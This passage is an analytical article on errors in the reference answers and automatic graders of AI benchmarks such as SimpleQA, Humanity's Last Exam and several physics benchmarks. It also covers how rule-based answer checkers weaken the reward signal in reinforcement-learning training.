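OpenAI's main protection against wrong answers was to have a second trainer answer each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Wei and colleagues then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read the 56 and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to trainer errors. The other 28 involved a real fault in the question or reference answer, so the researchers estimate an error rate of about 3%. One faulty question was about John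 Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was shown at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

The 3% covers only errors that made the third trainer disagree. If all three trainers relied on the same mistaken page, the check would count the reference as correct. That could easily happen, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

The filter probably added little to SimpleQA's error rate. It required only one wrong answer out of four, and the questions were obscure enough that GPT-4o answered just 38% of the finished set correctly. If 70% of the sound candidate questions passed the filter, for example, a 5% error rate would rise only to 7% before the second trainer removed most of the mistakes.

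### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the benchmark down to 1,000 questions. They work at Google, and they report the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after every step. The score is an F-score, calculated from the number of correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and questions not attempted (n):

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Gemini attempted about 99% of the final questions, so its F-score is nearly the same as its accuracy. This F-score is unrelated to token F1.

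| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
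| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add accepted ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the 3,326 discarded questions were removed for reasons other than wrong answers. Half were near-duplicates or shared a source with another question. For example, the original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Only 145 were discarded because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed.

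Those 145 questions are still 12% of the 1,218 that reached this stage, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures measure different things, because a question with conflicting sources can have a correct reference, and Haas and colleagues corrected some wrong references instead of discarding the questions. Earlier steps had also raised the share of wrong references. When several questions shared a source page, the researchers preferred to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly according to the existing reference. If one question in such a group had a wrong reference, it was likely to be the one they kept. They applied the same preference when removing similar questions and balancing topics.

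Resolving the conflicts raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 56.5. If these scores are accuracies, Gemini had matched the reference on roughly 52 of the 145 discarded questions, or 36%. It did much worse on those questions than on the rest, as one would expect if many of them had faulty references.

The accepted ranges raised Gemini's score by another 1.9 points, or about 20 questions, although neither the questions nor Gemini's knowledge had changed. The researchers then removed 73 questions that leading models all answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. Gemini must have answered about 71 of those 73 correctly.

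This last filter also selects for wrong references, but the effect is tiny. The 73 discarded questions almost certainly had correct references, since several models agreed with them. Any errors among the 1,073 therefore stayed in and make up a larger share of the remaining 1,000. If there were 30, their share rose from 2.8% to 3.0%. Dropping 7% of the questions can raise the error rate by at most about 7% of its value. It also helped that the sources had been checked before this filter was applied.

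There is also some evidence that few errors remain. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly when they can search the web, which would be impossible if many references contradicted online sources. This result would not reveal references that repeat a mistake found online.

Gemini's final score is only half a point above its original one because two changes nearly cancelled out. Removing faulty questions and grading numbers more fairly made the benchmark easier, and choosing hard questions made it harder. The average across all 13 models barely changed, but GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to pick hard questions, and the two Claude models are successors to another. A model is bound to do worse on questions chosen because it failed them, so the losses may be a poor measure of what these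 models know. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a successor to the third model, gained slightly, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

### Changes to the grading prompt

Both versions of the benchmark use a language-model judge, which marks each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". To find weaknesses in OpenAI's prompt, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times with high randomness, then read the responses on which its verdicts varied most.

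The largest change is that the new references give an accepted range for numeric answers, whereas OpenAI's judge prompt required them to match the reference to its last significant figure. Small counts must still be exact, medium-sized quantities usually get a margin of about 1%, and very large ones about 5%. The reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is now 8,282, with anything from 8,199 to 8,365 accepted, so an answer of 8,333 passes.

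The ranges also let wrong answers through. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference is 2,111,578, and the old judge rejected an answer that was 46 visitors too low. The new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so an answer can be off by 100,000 and still be marked correct. Part of the 1.9-point gain may come from false acceptances, but Haas and colleagues don't separate this part from the rest of the gain.

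The new prompt also tells the judge to consider only the part of a response that answers the question, and to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference. This keeps the judge from wrongly rejecting long answers, but it also lets a response count as correct when it contains a false statement about something else.

Under the new rule, a response that lists several possible answers without settling on one counts as not attempted, whereas OpenAI's prompt gave a list of guesses about the names of Barack Obama's children as an example of an incorrect answer. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that listing guesses never improves a model's score, but their rule penalises such lists less than OpenAI's did, because an incorrect answer adds 2 to the denominator of the F-score and an unattempted one adds only 1. The new prompt also has more examples of how models avoid answering.

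### Humanity's Last Exam and FutureHouse's audit

HLE has 2,500 specialist-level questions in fields from mathematics to the humanities. Outside contributors wrote them, and a question went on to expert review only if leading models failed it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and that the models failed about 13,000 of them. Expert reviewers then chose the best questions, but they didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

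This filter was much stricter than SimpleQA's, since only about 19% of the attempts passed. If 5% of the attempts had wrong references and all of those passed, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27%, would have wrong references. The true number could be lower, because some attempts were revisions of earlier questions. Review should also have removed some of the errors. But checking a specialist's reasoning often takes more than five minutes, and HLE, unlike SimpleQA, didn't require a second trainer to reach the same answer independently.

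FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, audited HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions after its staff found them puzzling, and published the results in July 2025. Experts in the two fields and FutureHouse's own tools checked each answer, and the reasoning given for it, against published evidence. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

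One HLE question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that theory predicts it to be a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is noble. Published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that sensibly named a naturally occurring noble gas, such as radon, would be marked wrong.

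Other verdicts are less certain. According to HLE, adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for this, which is weaker evidence of an error than a source that contradicts it. The margin of 3.7 points also looks too small. FutureHouse calls it a 95% interval, but an interval that narrow would require about 580 questions by the usual formula. For a sample of 150, 3.7 points equals one standard error. If FutureHouse reported the standard error by mistake, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%.

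### The HLE team's lower estimate

In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that in their own checks, experts disagreed with about 15.4% of HLE's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. They replied that such disagreement is normal for benchmarks at this level, since doctors often disagree about complex questions. They attributed much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's to how questions were flagged. Their 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

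The two sides disagree more about how many experts must object than about the questions themselves. The 25% figure is too high because a lone dissenter can be mistaken. But in a narrow specialism, only one reviewer may know enough to spot an error, and a rule that requires more than one objection will then miss it. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 questions.

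HLE's scores are hard to interpret, even though other expert benchmarks may have similar error rates. If 15% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 85%. It can score higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

### HLE-Verified

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tried to check and repair the whole benchmark. They work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning supplied with it, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers made the final decisions and confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, models suggested other repairs, and a final group of experts chose among them. This produced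 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled uncertain, often because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

One clear error was in a question about where the damage lies in a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that moves the eye. HLE's answer was the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve originates. Another correction is more debatable. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. HLE's answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two jobs. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, though an engineer might defend the original answer.

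Some of the 1,143 revised questions needed changes only to the reasoning, which doesn't affect scores, so more than 668 of HLE's answers are correct. The next table therefore counts an item as repaired only if the question or the answer changed. It gives accuracy in percent on the text-only questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, HLE-Verified | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, HLE-Verified |
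|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the repaired questions. DeepSeek's overall gain is 11.5 in their table but 10.8 in their text, so the decimals are not very reliable. Qwen, their employer's model, doesn't seem to have benefited unfairly. It gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals, and the order of the models stayed the same except that Claude Opus 4.5 now narrowly leads where it had been tied.

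We can also estimate how common the repairs were from the two sets of gains. If only the repaired questions changed a model's score, dividing its overall gain by its gain on the repaired questions gives the share of all questions that were repaired. For Gemini this is 7.8/29.9, or 26%, and the result is the same for four of the other six models. So Zhai and colleagues changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only items. That is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology and well above the HLE team's 15.4%. But the quarter includes repairs to faulty notation, by far the most common fault in the wording of computer science questions, and a model may have understood some of those questions anyway. On the other hand, it leaves out any errors among the 689 uncertain questions.

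### Why the repaired questions were easier

After the repairs, every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the others. If 26% of the questions were repaired, Grok scored about 24% on the others and 43% on the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the others and 52% on the repaired ones. Gemini's two scores were nearly equal.

This is expected given the failure filter. A question with a correct reference had to be hard enough that the models failed it to get into HLE, but an easy question could also get in if its reference was wrong. Models can therefore answer some of these questions once someone corrects the reference.

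Two other explanations may also apply. The unrepaired questions include the uncertain ones, whose remaining faults would hold scores down. Models were also used in the repairs. When strong models consistently failed a question, it could go back to the experts for review, and a model that drafted repairs was given earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, but an unsure specialist may well side with an answer that several models share. Some of the 30 to 40 points would then come from moving the references towards the models' answers rather than towards the truth. A fair test would be to give a sample of the repaired questions to experts who had seen neither the old reference nor any model's answer.

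The models originally scored only 8% to 20% on the repaired questions, which is how often they had matched the faulty versions. FutureHouse found one way this can happen. HLE's answer to one question is that a single-dose ampule of medicine may be used for up to an hour after opening in a sterile environment. FutureHouse read the official standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and concluded that an ampule must be used immediately. But slides on a pharmacy board's website can give the impression that the hour applies to both, and AI research tools that find the slides often repeat HLE's answer. On such a question, a model that relies on the misleading source scores higher than one that reads the standard correctly.

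## Physicists re-grade six benchmarks in 2026

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, investigated why leading models scored poorly on physics benchmarks while physicists who used them in their own work found them very capable. The team examined answers that benchmarks had marked wrong and worked out where each mistake lay, whereas HLE's auditors had counted wrong reference answers.

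The physicists took text-only questions with definite final answers from six benchmarks. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics is more advanced. Experts wrote the questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of HLE), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt (research-level problems from most areas of physics).

### How reviewers assigned the blame

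Reviewers gave each case one of three labels. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference. A grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejected. A "benchmark error", or key error, is a fault in the question or the reference. Reviewers used this last label whenever it applied, even if the model was also wrong.

The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, then asked physics PhD students to review the 250 questions it failed. Each student saw the question, the reference answer, the model's response and a preliminary AI-written review. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and gave the same label to 140 (71%). A third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those, both students had agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only on whether the error was in the grader or the benchmark.

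For the other two benchmarks, specialists checked all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 56 of CritPt's 70, whether or not the model had failed them.

| Benchmark | Cases | Model errors | Grader errors | Key errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
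| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases (6%). But the total includes 51 key errors that specialists found in questions from the last two benchmarks, and the model may have passed some of those questions. Of the 250 answers that a grader had rejected, 143 involved key errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 were model errors (5%).

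Even the 5% is probably too low for an ordinary test run, because questions from PHYBench and HLE-Physics were reviewed only if the model failed them five times. A model that makes occasional mistakes will usually get a question right at least once in five tries, but if the reference answer is wrong, its correct answers can be marked wrong every time.

### A rope tension that scored zero

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball has weight P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

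The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the top ball presses on each lower ball with a force of P/√6. The outward part of that force is P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3 × T. Setting the two equal gives T = P/(3√6), which was GPT-5.6-Sol's answer.

The reference is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18

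Both are about 0.136P. PHYBench's grader, which scores an answer by how much editing separates its expression from the reference, gave the model 0 out of 100. EM makes the same mistake when it rejects "It was known as Peking". (Developers also use rule-based checkers to reward models during training, where a false rejection does a different kind of harm.)

PRISM-Physics also has a rule-based grader, which caused 48 of its 74 rejections. In one of those 48, on a problem about a diver slowing down under water, the model gave the right result for all four parts. The clearest differences from the reference were in notation, such as bx/m for (b/m)x.

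Grader errors of this kind can also distort comparisons between models. On PHYBench, correction raised Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 46.5% to 89.9%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from 39.5% to 87.6%, and GPT-5.6-Sol from 26.5% to 90.2%. The original 20-point gap between Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol presumably came mostly from the way they write formulas.

### Faulty references and a repaired question

Some of the reference answers are easy to confirm as wrong. An HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so this ratio can't be negative, yet the reference was −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector and offers three possible times, but gives no distance or speed.

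Other questions lacked an assumption. CritPt's challenge 44 is to calculate the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of interacting spins, to three decimal places for an interaction strength of 1. Physicists write spins either as Pauli matrices, which take the values +1 and −1, or as spin operators, which take the values +½ and −½. The energy is a sum of products of two spins, so it is four times as large with Pauli matrices. Both conventions are common, and the question didn't specify one. The specialist repaired it by writing out the energy formula with Pauli matrices and left the rest unchanged.

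This happened in a benchmark whose problems had received an average of more than 40 hours of expert review each, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Scores before and after correction

Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty questions from PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, repaired those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt where they could, and tested the models again. A language-model judge graded all the corrected sets. The scores below are GPT-5.6-Sol's, averaged over four attempts (five for CritPt's original score).

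Removing questions can raise a model's score even if nothing else changes. The score rises most if the model had missed every removed question. Its number of correct answers then stays the same, so its score is multiplied by the old number of questions divided by the new number. The fourth column gives this upper limit.

| Benchmark | Questions, before and after | Original score (%) | Removal alone, at most (%) | Corrected score (%) |
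|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5 | 30.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0 | 17.6 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0 | 100 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3 | 41.9 | 87.5 |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removal explains only a few points of the rise. Nearly all of it comes from replacing a grader that couldn't recognise equivalent formulas. The new judge may accept some wrong answers, and the reviewers would not have noticed because they checked only rejected answers. Such errors are unlikely to raise the scores much here. If 10% of the answers are wrong and the judge accepts one in ten of those, the score is 1 point too high.

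### Removal explains the whole rise on HLE-Physics

The original score of 47.3% on HLE-Physics corresponds to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If all of those were among the 116 questions that remained after the audit, the model would have scored 82.3% on them. The corrected score is slightly lower, so removing the other 86 questions could account for the whole increase. The score is probably below 82.3% because the researchers used separate runs to choose which questions to remove, and in the scored runs the model matched the reference answer on about 4 of the 86.

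Removing the questions can still be justified, because a question with a faulty reference is a poor test of a model. If all 86 were faulty, 78.7% is the better estimate. But the result depends heavily on the reviewers' labels. For every ten sound questions that the model missed and the reviewers removed by mistake, the corrected score is about 6 points too high. Two students reviewed 84 of the HLE-Physics questions, and on 13 of these one attributed the error to the benchmark and the other to the model. Since the final count has only 8 model errors, the third review must have ruled out model error in at least 5 of the 13.

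The 86 questions are also 43% of the benchmark, well above the share another group of physicists found. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* started from 99 HLE physics questions and added no selection for model failures beyond HLE's own entry filter. Its reviewers found wrong or unphysical references for 16 questions and dropped 11 during labelling because they were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. Allowing for overlap, about a quarter of the 99 had some fault. If a quarter of the 202 questions were faulty and GPT-5.6-Sol missed all of them, removing only those would raise its score to 63%. The comparison is rough because that study left out multiple-choice and simple recall questions.

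Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after the exclusions cover different questions. But they argue that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference wrong, so the excluded questions are not simply ones that the model can't do. The question about the four stars is a clear example. However, they don't say how many of the 86 are like it, and a question can have a faulty reference and still be too hard for the model. Repairing the questions and testing the model on them would show how many it can answer. Leading models scored about 50% on the repaired questions in HLE-Verified. If GPT-5.6-Sol did the same on these 86, its score on all 202 would be about 66%, though it is a newer model and might well do better.

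Removing questions that one model failed also favours that model in comparisons. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points, partly because Fable had matched the reference answer on a few more of the removed questions than Sol had.

### Repairs raised the score on CMT-Benchmark

CMT-Benchmark gives stronger evidence because the specialists repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and dropped only one. The same judge graded the answers before and after. Dropping one question could add at most 1.2 points, so apart from chance differences between runs, about 25 of the 26 points gained must come from the repairs. If the model did equally well on the unchanged questions both times, its score on the repaired ones rose by more than 40 points.

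Some of that gain could come from making the questions easier. An assumption added to remove an ambiguity can also show a solver which method to use. The specialists were supposed to add only what a question needed to have a unique answer, but deciding what to add takes judgment, as one repair shows.

The question lists four statements about the quantum Ising model, another system of interacting spins, and asks which are correct. The original reference was a and c, and the model answered a and b. The specialist specified a one-dimensional chain, limited statement b to the case without a symmetry-breaking field, and replaced the quantity in statement c with a related one that does die away with distance. The new reference is a, b and c, and the model gave that answer to the revised question. The model's first answer was arguably better than the original reference, because c was false as printed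 and b was true in the case the specialist later specified. The revision therefore corrected a false rejection, but it also changed statement c from false to true.

### CritPt's auditors wrote their own answer key

CritPt's official reference answers are secret, and its grading server returns only a total score. So the specialists solved the problems themselves and used their solutions as a new answer key to check the model's answers.

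This order is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewers' answers were independent of the model's. The protocol had no rule withholding the model's answers from reviewers, and it allowed reviewers to use AI tools as long as they verified the results. A specialist who worked through a problem with GPT-5.6-Sol would be more likely to arrive at its answer, right or wrong. Each problem had only one reviewer, so nobody else solved it as a check.

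Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems under the new key. It had scored 32.3% on all 70 problems in the official test, which used the same wording. Ansari and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from differences in evaluation. They mention grader errors like those on PHYBench, but another difference is that their model could run calculations in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The official score came from a testing company that runs the original problems without an agent harness, the software that lets a model work with tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* page.

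Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale tests, yet its score rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, so tools can't explain all of the gains. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had tools, rose by 55 and 50 points, compared with Gemini's 37. Tools may account for part of the gains, but the models also differ in other ways.

Others have found similar problems in CritPt. For the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, experts corrected 31 of the benchmark's 71 problem statements. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, although another Claude model judged the answers. The CritPt team has since released a revised version, CritPt v2. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven leading models at its launch solved the same 30 of its 70 problems on all five attempts. Each therefore scored at least 43%, while the best score on the original,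 by the newer Claude Fable 5.2, is 35.7%. Models can run code in v2, so tools may again explain some of the difference.

Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of its main index to keep the test difficult. Any faulty references that remain in v2 are almost certainly among the other 40 problems, so they make up a larger share of those 40 than of v2 as a whole. The company has also replaced HLE in the index with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from HLE's makers.

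### Why key errors matter more as models improve

A fixed number of faulty questions does little harm while models make many mistakes of their own. Let f be the share of faulty questions, and assume that the grader always marks the model wrong on them. Let m be the share of sound questions that the model misses. The measured error rate is then f + (1 − f) × m, and the share of it that comes from key errors is

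f / (f + (1 − f) × m)

If the answer key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, a model that misses 40% of the other 950 makes 380 real mistakes. Key errors then cause 50 of its 430 measured errors, or 12%. For a model that misses only 2%, or 19 questions, the same 50 key errors make up 72% of its 69 measured errors.

Progress also becomes harder to see. If a new model misses 2% of the sound questions and its predecessor missed 4%, the real error rate has halved, but the measured rate falls only from 8.8% to 6.9%, or by about a fifth.

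The formula also shows how much the audit's choice of questions affected its results. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers found 8 model errors among the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, or 8%. But the model also answered incorrectly in 21% of its attempts at the 116 remaining questions, or about 25 questions per run. In a single run, then, the model itself would cause roughly 25 of 111 measured errors, or 22%, which is still a minority but a much larger share than the audit's 8%.

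In one of the remaining failures, on a question about an exploding projectile, the model applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where the fragments landed, although they can land at different times. In another, on a CMT-Benchmark question, it concluded that a system was superconducting and overlooked a case, allowed by the question, in which electrons can't move between sites. It is less clear that the model was wrong on a question about three Feynman diagrams. It correctly found the symmetry factors 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. Physicists often speak of "a symmetry factor of 1/2", so this question may also have two readings.

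### TheoPhysEval corrected its experts' solutions

A month later, in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) published 50 new theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI. The researchers didn't discard problems that models could solve, which would have raised the share of problems with wrong reference answers.

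They also avoided the rope-tension problem by asking for numbers. One specialist had asked for a formula for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The organisers added values for the particle's mass, its speed and the properties of the solid, so the answer became a pair of numbers that a program could check. After the final runs, an automated analysis still found two problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the organisers changed the key to accept the choices the models had made.

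With access to tools and the web, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21. Astra initially scored lower because it appeared to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. In each case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

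They don't say how many "several" is. If it was four, Astra would have scored 90% on the original key, and four of its five measured errors would have been errors in the key. Four faulty references would have made little difference to GLM's score, since it missed 29 problems even after the corrections. So a strong model is useful for finding faults in an answer key, because few of its disagreements with the key are its own mistakes.

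An error shared by the model and the specialist would still go unnoticed. Two independent derivations seldom reach the same wrong decimal number, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the derivations weren't always independent.

Astra's one remaining failure is also debatable. The problem shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it, and none of the five models found one. Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution plays somewhat on the terms of the question, but say they kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to bend the rules to make sense of imprecise data.

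## Reference matching as a training reward

Developers also use answer keys to train models, so a grading mistake changes the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method used to train most open reasoning models, the model writes several answers to a question, and a checker compares each one with the reference. Training then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The checker is often a set of rules, like the one that gave a correct answer about rope tension a score of zero.

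A popular version called GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about Beijing's former name:

| Answer | Correct? | EM reward | Advantage | Perfect checker's reward | Advantage |
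|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +0.58 |
| It was known as Peking | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Jicheng | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Canton | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.73 |

Exact match (EM) discourages two correct answers as strongly as the wrong one. If EM rejects every answer in a group, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How often checkers reject correct mathematics

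Most research on checkers concerns mathematics. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on four sets of training problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On the most challenging set they accepted 78%, and they did worse on answers from stronger models.

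*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports average recall (sensitivity) of 0.86 to 0.93 for mathematics and 0.35 to 0.58 for general science. Both ranges come from Huang and colleagues' study, so they don't independently confirm it. The figures rely on GPT-4o's judgments of whether answers agreed with the reference, so they leave out correct answers that the checkers rejected because the reference was wrong.

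The synthesis also reports a finding from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The researchers had a model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They counted a rejected answer as correct only if two language models both labelled it correct. When they read 200 of those answers themselves, they disagreed with the models on one.

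The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The checker accepted at most about 775,000 of the roughly one million responses. If nearly all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of roughly 860,000 correct answers, or about 10%, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and counted how many of the rewrites each of four checker configurations accepted. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, the widest range in the synthesis. Two configurations from the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so two labs can name the same checker in their papers and still reward different answers.

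These percentages don't show how often the checkers fail in training, because models don't produce all those rewrites equally often. The comparison is also less direct than Xin suggests by describing the inputs as identical. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle, so the number of inputs varies from 22,953 to 31,266.

### How errors weaken the signal

A simple model shows what such errors do to training. Let a be the false-acceptance rate, r the false-rejection rate and p the share of the model's answers that are correct. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − r, and a wrong one earns a. The average over all answers is

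a + (1 − a − r) × p

Subtracting this average, as GRPO does, leaves

correct answers: (1 − a − r) × (1 − p)

wrong answers: −(1 − a − r) × p

With a perfect checker, these would be 1 − p and −p. The checker's errors multiply both by 1 − a − r, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

Suppose 40% of the answers are correct, and the checker rejects 30% of the correct answers and accepts 5% of the incorrect ones. These errors multiply the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers by 1 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.65. Correct answers then average 0.39 above the overall mean reward instead of 0.60, and incorrect ones 0.26 below it instead of 0.40. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors also change, so the final signal is about 69% as strong as it would be with an error-free checker.

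As long as the factor is positive, training favours correct answers over wrong ones. At zero the rewards carry no information, and below zero training favours wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its final result. They estimate that a factor of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

That estimate is too optimistic for the end of training. When few answers are wrong, a perfect checker gives almost equal rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. False rejections keep the standard deviation large, which weakens this effect. According to Rad and colleagues' own equations, the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is the number of steps. Late in training, cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten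 times as many steps, instead of about three times as many without false rejections.

Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors then also lower the final accuracy, because they weaken the reward signal but not the penalty.

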